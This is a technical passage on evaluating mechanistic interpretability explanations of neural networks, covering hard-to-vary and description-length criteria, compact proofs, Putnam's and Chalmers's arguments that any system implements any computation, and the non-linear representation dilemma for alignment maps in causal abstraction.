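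Suppose a coin lands heads ten times, and the explanation E is that somebody chose at random between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. Under E, each toss has a 1/2 probability of landing heads. If the tosses were independent, ten heads would have a probability of 1/1024, but under E the probability is 1/2. The ratio of these two probabilities is 512, or nine bits of co-explanation.

Thomas Kuhn's list repeats accuracy and adds consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that weren't available when it was devised. The Deutschian virtues are falsifiability, which comes from Karl Popper, and being hard to vary. An explanation has the nomological virtue, which is based on Hempel's account, if it appeals to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between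 explanations.

They also give a formula for the last of these. An explanation E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc is accuracy and k is a measure of complexity. The neighbours of E are the explanations we can reach by inserting, deleting, substituting or transposing a few symbols. This handles patches to a theory well. The extra sentence about Demeter banishing heat adds complexity, so it has to pay for itself in accuracy. But replacing the contract with revenge may leave both terms about the same. If a local maximum can include ties, a suitably trimmed myth could pass. If it can't, then no explanation passes, because we can always replace "pair" with "couple".

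### The straightforward explanation

An instructive test case for the framework is the straightforward explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for the complete record of every multiplication and sum a network performs on an input. Every network has one for every input, and it amounts to a proof that the network gives the output it does. It satisfies all four conditions for validity, and it is accurate, precise and consistent. But it compresses nothing, treats each input separately and makes no novel predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also judge that it isn't hard to vary, because small changes to single weights typically don't affect the network's performance.

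The pair-matching network has a number like this in its output formula, Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). If we replace 0.99 with any number from 0 up to but not including 1, all 16 answers stay the same. So in an explanation of the answers, 0.99 is as arbitrary as the marriage contract. If we add a third kind of object with the code 2, the lower limit rises to 1/3, because with a smaller coefficient the network would get (0, 1, 0, 2) wrong. To explain why Y is exactly 0.01 on (1, 0, 0, 0), the coefficient must be exactly 0.99. This is why we didn't count the full list of weights, which has to account for every intervention, as vacuous in the first section.

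The argument about single weights is about changing the network, while Deutsch's criterion is about changing the explanation. These are nearly equivalent for a full trace, which copies the network number by number, but they can be very different for a shorter explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also score four existing methods. Clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and describes a typical member of each, gets a middle mark for being hard to vary. So do sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features have little effect on what the model then does, so they are effectively free parameters, and researchers can enlarge the dictionary without much justification. Circuits score well on causal structure but poorly on unification and general laws, because researchers mostly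 study one circuit at a time. Compact proofs, described below, get full marks for being hard to vary. These scores are qualitative judgements about methods, and Jaburi has worked on compact proofs himself.

### Description length

We can quantify the idea by counting the bits needed to write an explanation down. Under the minimum description length principle, we add the bits needed to specify the data given the explanation. If we measure complexity in bits and take logarithms to base 2, this total equals −hv(E), so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula gives higher scores to explanations that compress the data.

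A lookup table of the right answers to the pair-matching task needs one bit per input, which is 16 bits for two kinds of object, 81 for three and 10,000 for ten. The rule "answer 'equal' if both pairs match or neither does" stays the same length however many kinds there are. The claim that the hidden layer extracts what the output needs is also short, but it doesn't help us specify any of the answers, so we would still have to include the whole table. We can therefore detect this kind of empty explanation by measuring the total length of the explanation and whatever else is needed to specify the answers.

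Description length can't distinguish between equally short rivals. With two kinds of object, the three ways of pairing fit the answers equally well and take the same number of bits to state. Elton reports that Deutsch rejects simplicity as a substitute for his criterion on similar grounds, since "Demeter did it" is simple but easy to vary. Elton suggests measuring internal variability by the size of the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data equally well. That set would include all three pairings, but its size is hard to compute for a neural network.

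Description length has proved more useful for comparing ways of writing the same activations. The usual measure of simplicity for sparse autoencoders is how few features are active at once. A larger dictionary can reduce that number, but identifying each active feature then takes more bits, 10 in a dictionary of 1,024 features and 20 in one of about a million. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that counting bits instead of features, a method Ayonrinde helped develop, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and avoids splitting features needlessly. In their earlier paper, they accept that compression isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

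### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) assesses an explanation by how much work it saves in proving that a network performs well. To prove by brute force that the pair-matching network is right about objects with codes from 0 to 9, we would run it on all 10,000 inputs. If we know that h1 and h2 hold the first comparison, we can instead check the 100 possible first pairs to confirm that a = h1 + h2 is zero exactly when the objects match. We do the same for b and the 100 second pairs. Both sums are whole numbers from 0 to 9, so another 100 checks cover the output. The proof then takes 300 short checks instead of 10,000 runs.

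If we had grouped h1 with h3 instead, each group would depend on all four objects, and we couldn't skip any inputs. The claim that the hidden layer extracts what the output needs doesn't let us skip any either.

Gross and colleagues applied this approach to small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation was that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4.

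Each proof has two parts: a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from a model's weights, and an argument that the bound is valid whatever the weights are. The number of arithmetic operations in the program serves as the length of the proof. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program assumes the worst case, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. These are the average results for three of their 102 strategies:

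| Proof | What it relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model, and the unimportance of the numbers' order | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | Also, that attention grows with the size of a number, almost regardless of the last number | 70.2% | 2^21 |

The brute-force proof corresponds to the straightforward explanation, and its defect is its length. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter because it only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. These checks are enough, since the model must be right about a sequence if it is right about all the simpler ones that we can build from it while keeping its largest and last numbers.

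A mistaken explanation makes the bound worse but leaves such a proof valid, because the argument holds for any weights. In principle, then, we can change a clause of the explanation, rewrite the program to match and see how much guaranteed accuracy we lose. This comes closer to Deutsch's criterion than description length does. By comparing models, Gross and colleagues found some support for the link between more accurate explanations and tighter bounds. The explanation assumes that attention scores vary only with the size of the number attended to. In models where this was closer to true, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds, although even the clearest trend explained only 41% of the variation.

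In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that a more detailed explanation of how networks carry out group operations gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. Group operations are a family of mathematical tasks that includes the one addressed by the two contradictory explanations, so compact proofs may help settle such disputes. The main obstacle was that someone had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how, in principle, to construct one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers at once.

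Large models are a harder case because small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. A short proof with a tight bound is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but failing to find such a proof is weak evidence against it.

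### Wording, robustness and falsehood

Whether an explanation is hard to vary seems to depend on its wording. Changing "first" to "second" takes one word in English but might take a paragraph in another notation. Elton points out that we can turn any explanation into any other with enough additions and subtractions, so the criterion only makes sense if we restrict which variants count.

For neural networks, we can base this restriction on interventions. Two explanations are genuine rivals if they predict different results for some possible intervention, whether or not anyone has carried it out. Replacing "pair" with "couple" is then a rewording, while replacing "first" with "second" produces a rival, in any notation. The two claims about g are closer to rewordings than they looked, because they disagree only about inputs with missing objects, which the network can't receive.

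This leaves some room for judgement, because we can always invent a rival explanation that agrees with the original everywhere except on one input that nobody has tried. On Deutsch's account, the rival is a bad explanation unless somebody can say why that input should be special. We can't make that judgement by counting symbols.

A second objection is that real mechanisms are often robust. In the network with the backup unit k, for example, zeroing h1 on (1, 0, 0, 0) doesn't change Y. But a robust network can still have an explanation that is hard to vary, such as "k takes over when h1 fails". If we replaced k with h2 in that explanation, we would expect h2 to rise when we zero h1, but h2 stays at 0.

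The same goes for the tolerance around 0.99. An explanation of the 16 answers can state that the coefficient must be at least 0 and less than 1. We can't move either limit, because the network gets (1, 0, 0, 0) wrong at 1 and (1, 0, 1, 0) wrong below 0. So being able to change a weight without affecting performance doesn't by itself count against an explanation of the network. It counts against the full trace because the trace gives an exact number when a range would be enough.

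Finally, a false explanation can be hard to vary. The claim that h1 alone holds the first comparison is false, but it passed the first section's two patches from (1, 0, 0, 0). If we replace h1 with any other hidden unit, or "first" with "second", the claim no longer passes. As long as those patches are our only evidence, adding h2 makes the claim longer without making it more accurate, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula ranks the false claim above the true one.

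Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, accepts that a good explanation may be less true than a bad one, because an explanation's truth never changes but its quality depends on what else we know at the time. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so at least one is false, yet neither has a rival that explains the same things as well. The advantage of a hard-to-vary explanation is that a failed prediction counts heavily against it. For example, "h1 alone" fails when we patch from (0, 1, 0, 0), and its defenders have to bring in h2, which means abandoning the claim that h1 is enough.

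This reply gives up part of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's position, since they regard the virtues as signs of truth. Philosophers disagree about whether they are. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, places the absence of ad hoc parts among the pragmatic virtues, which give us reasons to prefer a theory whether or not it is true. The pragmatic reading is enough for judging vacuity, because we only need to know whether the evidence favours this explanation over its rivals. But the formula compares an explanation only with versions that differ by a few words, so it could miss an entirely different algorithm that might fit the same evidence just as well.

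## Proofs that any system can be matched to any computation

Testing an explanation against a rival that differs by one word is easier than finding out how many entirely different algorithms would fit the same network. Several authors have offered proofs that, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm will fit. If such a proof covers the tests that interpretability researchers run, passing those tests gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. The proofs all depend on the freedom to choose which states of the system correspond to which states of the computation.

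### The rock and the wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known of these proofs in 1988, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*. It concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and its rule is that each leads to the other. If it starts in A, it goes through A, B, A, B.

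Now suppose we watch a rock for four minutes. Radiation and gravity from outside keep disturbing it, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s1 be the collection of physical states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on. We define a as "s1 or s3" and b as "s2 or s4", then match a to A and b to B. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B. (Putnam's own example has seven stages, but the argument is the same.)

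The same four minutes will also do for a different automaton, in which C leads to D, D leads to E, and E leads back to itself:

| Minute | Rock | Alternating automaton | Second automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A | C |
| 2 | s2 | B | D |
| 3 | s3 | A | E |
| 4 | s4 | B | E |

This time we match s1 to C, s2 to D, and "s3 or s4" to E. We could do the same for any automaton and for any object that never repeats a state. Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to run the right computation. If a rock runs every computation, then either rocks have minds or the view is wrong.

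John Searle gave a looser version in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle concluded that computation is an interpretation that an observer assigns to a system, rather than something we discover in its physics.

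"The rock runs the alternating automaton" is vacuous in this report's sense, since the same claim about another automaton would be equally well supported. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, thinks the mistake is somewhere other than in treating "s1 or s3" as a natural physical state. He doesn't rely on that objection because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

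### What the rock would have done

Putnam's matching covers only what the rock did during those four minutes. On Chalmers's account, a system runs an automaton only if it would also make the right transitions in other circumstances. If a passing lorry had shaken the ground in the second minute, the rock might never have entered s2. Putnam argued that being in state a causes the rock to enter state b, but his argument takes as given all outside influences on the rock during the next minute.

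An automaton can also have states that a particular run never visits. If we add states F and G to the alternating automaton, with F leading to G and G to F, Putnam's matching assigns no state of the rock to either. Chalmers argues that Putnam matched the rock to a trace, the list of states from a single run, and not to the automaton itself. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends against Chalmers the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. A trace is not enough for interpretability, because an interchange intervention tests what a network would do in a state that ordinary inputs may never produce.

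The demand for counterfactuals is easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays where it is set). When the dial is at 1, we match the clock's successive states to A, B, A, B. When it is at 2, we match them to F, G, F, G. Every state of the automaton now has a physical counterpart, and every transition is reliable. Chalmers uses this construction to prove that a system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

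Adding inputs and outputs only partly solves the problem. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that does a long calculation to test whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Suppose we give the simple machine a dial and a complete record of its inputs. We can work out from the record which state the prime tester would be in after the same inputs, and match the record to that state. By this standard, the simple machine tests for primes, and all its counterfactuals are correct. More generally, a system with a dial and an input record implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior.

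Chalmers's remedy requires states to have separate parts, which an undivided record of inputs lacks. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, and each component must correspond to a distinct physical region of the system. The system must make the right transition from every combination of the components' values, including combinations that no ordinary run produces.

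The patches on the pair-matching network imposed a similar requirement, since copying h1 and h2 varied the first comparison independently of the second. Requiring separate parts was enough to exclude the crosswise method there, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The philosopher Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a system to implement several complex automata at once.

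If the same grouping of physical states into true and false must apply to inputs and output, a device can support more than one computation without supporting every computation. One example is a device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low, medium or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only "high" counts as true, the device computes "and". If "medium" and "high" both count as true, it computes "or". Both descriptions are correct for every combination of inputs. But no grouping of the three levels makes the device compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true.

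### Recoding the activations

Causal abstraction defines the requirement for separate parts and counterfactuals mathematically. To apply it, we write the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier variables. We assign each variable a non-overlapping group of units in the network and a function that computes the variable's value from those units. In the pair-matching network, for example, we assign h1 and h2 to the first comparison, and the function returns "same" when both are zero.

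Let τ be the function that turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω be the function that turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

In practice, researchers allow only interventions that set a group of units to values the network itself can produce, as an interchange intervention does.

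Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers found no such grouping in a network trained on the pair-matching task, but that rotating the activations was enough to reveal one. We can see why with a layer of two units, u = a + b and v = a − b, where a and b are the distances within the two pairs, as before. With the output Y = ReLU(|v| − 0.99u), this network gives the same answers as the original.

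On the base (0, 0, 1, 0), u is 1 and v is −1. On the source (1, 0, 0, 0), both are 1. If we copy the first comparison from source to base, the algorithm predicts "equal", since both pairs now contain different objects. But the network answers "unequal" whether we copy u, v or both, because neither unit holds the first comparison. To isolate it, we recode the layer:

a = (u + v)/2, b = (u − v)/2

The base becomes a = 0, b = 1, and the source becomes a = 1, b = 0. We copy a from the source into the base, which gives a = 1, b = 1, and translate back to u = 2, v = 0. The output is then 0, which means "equal", as predicted.

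A recoding like this is an alignment map, usually written φ. It must be invertible, so that we can return to the network's own activations after changing the code. An interchange intervention through φ produces the new activations

h_new = φ⁻¹(the source's code in the chosen places, the base's code in the others)

and the rest of the network runs from there.

Recoding can also create a variable that no part of the system computes. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two internal parts. One, d1, records whether the first pair matches. The other, d2, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies it. Nothing records whether the second pair matches, but we can infer it from d1 and d2, because any two of these three facts determine the third. If we take d1 and the inferred comparison as our code, the circuit becomes the pair-matching algorithm, and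 every interchange intervention has the predicted effect. But to change the first comparison and leave the second alone, we have to overwrite d1 and also write the new final answer into d2, which the circuit just copies to its output.

### Training a map

Nobody knows the right map for a trained network in advance, so researchers use machine learning to find one. In distributed alignment search, which Geiger introduced with several co-authors, the procedure is as follows:

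1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many places in the recoded layer will hold each variable.
2. Draw a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base, with the variable set to its value on the source. The result is the target output.
3. Carry out the matching interchange intervention on the network through the current version of φ.
4. Adjust φ so that the network gives the target a higher probability, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
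5. After many repetitions, test φ on pairs of inputs that it was not trained on, and count how often the network outputs the target.

The share of correct outputs in the last step is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. When a task has two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

Training and scoring depend only on the network's final output. The search selects the map φ for producing the target, so a map that supplies part of the answer itself can score as well as one that finds a variable the network already uses. The more complicated the map is allowed to be, the more of the answer it can supply.

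Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compare three kinds of map, each of which goes with a hypothesis about how networks encode information:

| Map | What it does to the activations | Hypothesis about encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leaves them as they are, so each variable needs its own units | Privileged bases: individual units are the natural places to look for information |
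| Linear | Rotates or reflects them | Linear representation: information lies in directions, or flat subspaces, which may cut across many units |
| Non-linear | Transforms them by any invertible function | Non-linear representation: information may lie in curved regions of any shape |

The non-linear maps were reversible residual networks, which split the activations into two halves and repeatedly add a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same amount undoes each step, so the map is invertible however complicated the learned functions are. Adding layers and hidden units makes the map more powerful.

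There is some evidence for each hypothesis. Researchers have found single neurons with an interpretable role, and much successful work on language models uses only linear maps. Against linearity, Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. People disagree about whether these findings count against linearity, because a feature can occupy several dimensions and still combine with others by simple addition. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. They do cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's position in the magnitude of an activation pattern, so no linear map can isolate the position.

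### How to match a network to the wrong algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, and the network meets five assumptions, then every algorithm that gives the right answers for the task is an abstraction of the network. The algorithm has to give the right answers because the network does too. The match holds under interchange interventions on any combination of the algorithm's variables, with values taken from any inputs.

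The theorem doesn't apply when we try to match the original pair-matching network to the crosswise method, which compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4. The network's first hidden layer doesn't retain whether x1 equals x3, so no map can recover that information from the layer.

Suppose we add a unit to that layer:

m = x1 + 2x2 + 4x3 + 8x4

It takes a different value, from 0 to 15, on each of the 16 inputs. We give it no outgoing weight, so, like h5, it has no effect on the answer. The network still works by matching pairs, but the layer now has five units and retains all the information in the input.

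Next we choose a code in which every place identifies the input. The simplest such code has the value of m in all five places, so that (0, 0, 0, 0) becomes [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] and (1, 1, 0, 0), where m is 3, becomes [3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. We declare that the first place holds the comparison of x1 with x3.

Now we copy the first place from the source (1, 1, 0, 0) into the base (0, 0, 0, 0), which gives [3, 0, 0, 0, 0]. No ordinary input has this code, so we haven't yet said which activations it translates back into. But we can tell from it what the source and base were, and so what the crosswise method would output. The method predicts "unequal", because x1 and x3 differ in the source while x2 and x4 match in the base. We therefore need activations that make the network answer "unequal", such as h1 = 1, h2 = h3 = h4 = 0 and m = 16, a value m never takes on a real input.

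There are 240 mixed codes of this kind, one for every pair of different inputs. For each code, we work out the crosswise method's answer. If it is "unequal", we use the same values of h1 to h4, and if it is "equal", we set h1 to h4 to 0. In both cases we give m a new value, which keeps the map invertible. When the base and source are the same, the code is an ordinary one, and the network's own answer is correct. The crosswise method now has an IIA of 100% over all 256 pairs.

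The network has not started comparing x1 with x3. We made that comparison when we built φ, and the later layers only read off the answer. We could have built an equally good map for an algorithm that counts the 1s.

The general proof constructs such a map layer by layer. One place in each layer holds no algorithm variables and preserves the information about the input and any earlier interventions. The code at each new layer therefore contains enough information to determine what the algorithm would do next, and the map translates any unfamiliar combination into activations that lead to the required output.

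Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger version of the old triviality arguments, and it closely parallels Chalmers's construction. Chalmers used an input record and a dial to match a system to any automaton with the same outputs. In the theorem, the unit m is the input record, and the original network already has the right outputs. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts was meant to prevent such matches, but he required each part to be a distinct physical region, whereas one place in a code can depend on every unit in the layer. The code has parts that we can vary independently even when the network has no corresponding parts.

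With the match, we can still use φ to produce whatever output the crosswise method would give if its first comparison were changed, so the network implements the method in the minimal sense that Geiger and colleagues accept. But a researcher can't learn from the match how the network computes its answer, because the map would work just as well for any rival algorithm.

### The five assumptions

| Assumption | What the proof needs it for |
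|---|---|
| The set of possible inputs is countable, so we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on | There are always unused activations left for the mixed codes |
| No layer loses information about the input | Each place in the code can identify the input |
| Every output is reachable from every layer | Each mixed code has suitable activations to translate into |
| The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer | Every variable has its own place, and the information survives |
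| The network solves the task | Runs without an intervention also agree with the algorithm |

The assumption that the possible inputs are countable holds for language models, because a text is a finite string from a finite vocabulary. It fails for networks whose inputs are arbitrary real numbers. A layer of real-valued activations has uncountably many states, so even running the model on every possible text would leave some unused. On an actual computer, activations have finite precision, so the number of unused states is limited, though enormous in a large layer.

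The assumption that no information is lost looks much stronger, because ReLU units often discard information, and our original network violates it. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with randomly chosen weights satisfies it with probability 1, ignoring the limits of numerical precision. For trained models, they cite work that reconstructed texts from their embeddings almost perfectly. The assumption can hold even when a trained network ignores a distinction for all practical purposes, as long as the network doesn't erase it. If a layer's activations on two prompts differ only in the tenth decimal place, the proof can use that difference even if nothing else in the network responds to it.

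Reachability can fail when a language model's vocabulary is much larger than its final layer, because there may be words that no activations could make the model's top prediction. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice. The pair-matching network has only two answers, and activations in its first hidden layer can produce both.

The fitting assumption limits which algorithms "any algorithm" covers. A variable that depends on another has to go in a later layer, so a network with three layers can't implement a calculation with ten successive steps. This excludes very few of the algorithms that researchers propose for large models, because those are usually short.

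The last assumption excludes untrained networks and trained ones that never learned the task, but a network that violates it can still have a high IIA. Suppose we rewired our network so that it gave the wrong answer on all 16 inputs but could still produce either answer from the hidden layer. We could build φ as before, choosing activations that lead to the required output in the rewired network. The 240 pairs with different inputs would still give the correct output, and only the 16 pairs with identical inputs would fail, so the IIA would be 94%.

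### Experiments on the pair-matching task

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find one by training. Sutter and colleagues investigated this second question, starting with a version of the pair-matching task in which each object was a list of four real numbers. The trained network had three layers with 16 hidden units and answered almost perfectly.

They tested three algorithms. The first performs both comparisons and then checks whether the results agree. The second stores only the result of the first comparison and does the rest in one step. The third copies the first object, x1, into a variable and computes the answer from this copy and the other three objects.

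For the two algorithms that store comparisons, the identity map generally did worst. Linear maps did well in the early layers but much worse in the third. With a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. A researcher who used only linear maps might instead conclude that the network makes its comparisons early and no longer has them in usable form by the third layer.

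Sutter and colleagues then tried the algorithm with both comparisons on networks with random weights. The most complex map had an IIA above 80% in the best of five runs. An untrained network hasn't learned to make these comparisons, so most of this success must come from the map. As training went on, simpler maps also began to score well. This suggests that training changes something relevant, but that we can see the change only if we keep the map simple.

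The algorithm that copies x1 stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even on the trained network. If a map this powerful could match a network to any algorithm, it should have succeeded here too. Sutter and colleagues believe that the non-linear map was too small, since other experiments suggested that the hidden layers do encode x1. The algorithm also seems harder to match, because swapping a comparison means swapping one bit, whereas after swapping x1, the output depends on whether four numbers from the source exactly match four numbers from the base.

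The search can therefore fail, so a high score is not guaranteed for every algorithm, at least with maps of this size. This failure doesn't contradict the theorem or show that the network ignores x1. The maps were hard to learn only for this algorithm and easy enough for the other two, although Geiger and colleagues mention the difficulty as a general finding.

### Experiments on language models

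For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models available at many sizes and stages of training. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's single internal variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name if the order is ABAB and the first if it is ABBA. The mango prompt has the order ABBA, so copying in the variable from an ABAB prompt should change the output to "Kristi".

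This algorithm is much coarser than the three-step account Wang and colleagues gave for GPT-2 small. It doesn't specify how the model detects the repeated name or moves the right name to the output. The alignment map has only one yes-or-no variable to find or create.

The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. With a sufficiently complex non-linear map applied to the middle layer, the results were:

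| Model | Learns the task? | IIA before training | IIA after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 31M | No | 100% | Reduced |
| Pythia 70M | No | 100% | Reduced |
| Pythia 160M | Yes | 100% | Near-perfect |
| Pythia 410M | Yes | 100% | Near-perfect |

The maps matched all of the untrained models perfectly to an algorithm for continuing English sentences, even though these models had learned nothing about English. Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm to the two small models after training, though less well than before. They suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the relevant information harder for the map to extract. From IIA alone, we would conclude that training had made these two models less like the algorithm, but they failed at the task both before and after training.

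Sutter and colleagues also tested the 410M model at different stages of training. The model began to get the answers right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, so its score did not indicate when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. A linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

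Unlike the lookup table we built for the crosswise method, these maps learned something general about the prompts. They worked on pairs of inputs that were not in the training data, but failed on names that did not appear in it. In an untrained model, the middle layer still carries information about which words the prompt contains and where. The map may have learned to extract the order of the names from this information and then write in whatever activations produce the right name.

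With non-linear maps this powerful, "the model runs the ABAB–ABBA algorithm" is a vacuous explanation of a high IIA, because an untrained model scores at least as high. The linear result is more informative because the untrained model didn't match it. But the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that the linear map may also have learned part of the task.

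Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, the test can fail, but we may miss variables that the network encodes in some other way. If we allow any map, we can find those variables, but we will also find ones that the network doesn't use. To choose between these options on principle, we would need to know how the network encodes information, which is part of what we were using the test to find out. They find it intuitive that the linear map is more trustworthy here, because its score tracks the model's performance, but admit they can't justify this formally. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. Researchers who train probes have debated the same trade-off for years without settling it.

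## Which mappings from network to algorithm to allow

The circuit with parts d1 and d2 from the last section is a useful test for any rule about which alignment maps to allow. d1 is 1 if the first pair matches, and d2 is 1 if the final answer is "equal". The circuit never computes the second comparison, but we can recover it by applying XNOR to d1 and d2. XNOR returns 1 when its two inputs are the same and 0 when they differ.

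| First pair | Second pair | d1 | d2 | XNOR(d1, d2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If we use d1 and the last column as the code, the circuit passes every interchange test of the two-step pair-matching algorithm. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would therefore want to say that the circuit runs this algorithm.

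Interventions on the circuit's own parts suggest that it doesn't implement the algorithm. Copying d1 from one run to another never changes the output, because nothing reads d1. If we deleted d1, the circuit would still give the right answer on every input, but we could no longer recover the second comparison, since d2 alone doesn't determine it. When we change the first comparison through the code, the output changes only because the map works out a new final answer and writes it into d2, so the map carries out the algorithm's last step, not the circuit.

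A good rule would exclude this map and the one that matched our network to the crosswise method, but keep the rotation that recovered the distances a and b from the units u = a + b and v = a − b. That rotation only separates the two distances, and the network's later layers compare them.

### Linear maps only

A linear map can only form weighted sums of activations. Units in the next layer also start by computing weighted sums, so if a weighted sum recovers a piece of information, later parts of the network can easily read it. Neuroscientists often use linear maps for the same reason, although Geiger and colleagues note that some consider these maps too permissive and others too restrictive.

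Linear maps also can't compare two results. If we swap the first comparison in the d1/d2 circuit through a linear map, the new value of d2 is the sum of one amount that depends on the source and another that depends on the base. That sum has to be high when the source's first pair and the base's second pair are both "same" or both "different", and low in the two mixed cases. But the two sums that must be high add up to the same total as the two that must be low, so at least one of the four cases fails. The rule therefore excludes the map we wanted it to exclude.

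The argument applies to any layer from which the network computes a yes-or-no answer using only a weighted sum. The last hidden layer is usually one of these, which may be why linear maps did so much worse in the third layer of the network that Sutter and colleagues trained to match pairs.

Sutter and colleagues also tried linear maps on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to decide whether x3 = x4 and also x1 = x2 or x5 = x6 (or both). One algorithm stores "x1 = x2 and x3 = x4" and "x3 = x4 and x5 = x6", and outputs "true" if either holds. The other stores "x3 = x4" and "x1 = x2 or x5 = x6", and outputs "true" only if both hold. They trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer and another to hold the second algorithm's. With linear maps, each network matched its own algorithm almost perfectly in that layer, but matched the other algorithm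 only about 75% of the time in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

This is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish rival algorithms, but the conditions favoured them. The training placed each variable in its own group of units, which guaranteed that a linear map could find it. In networks that learned the same task without this guidance, the linear score for the first algorithm rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while the non-linear score stayed near perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest the network may have moved from a simple code to a non-linear one. It may instead have stopped storing those two results separately, and we can't tell from the scores which happened.

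A linear map can also fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong variable. Researchers first reported that a language model trained on the board game Othello encoded the board non-linearly. Later work found that the model linearly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Colour is the XNOR of whether the disc belongs to the player to move and whether that player is black, so a linear map can miss it even when the model encodes both facts linearly.

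It is still unclear whether pretrained large language models have causal variables that only a non-linear map can isolate. A linear map can handle the circle of weekdays by assigning the plane that contains it to two coordinates of the map's output, so the circle is not an example. Geiger and colleagues know of no example, but they expect that researchers will have to deal with geometries more complex than linear ones.

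Linear maps still allow mistakes of the d1/d2 kind when the algorithm's last step is a sum. Suppose a circuit adds four numbers. It stores p = x1 + x2, computes the total t in one step from all four inputs, and outputs t. Subtracting p from t gives x3 + x4, which the circuit never computes separately. With p and t − p as the code, every intervention agrees with an algorithm that adds each pair and then adds the two results. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps could only rotate and reflect, which rules out this match. But no rotation can separate two variables that a network stores along non-perpendicular directions, even if its later layers use both.

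### Trading complexity against accuracy

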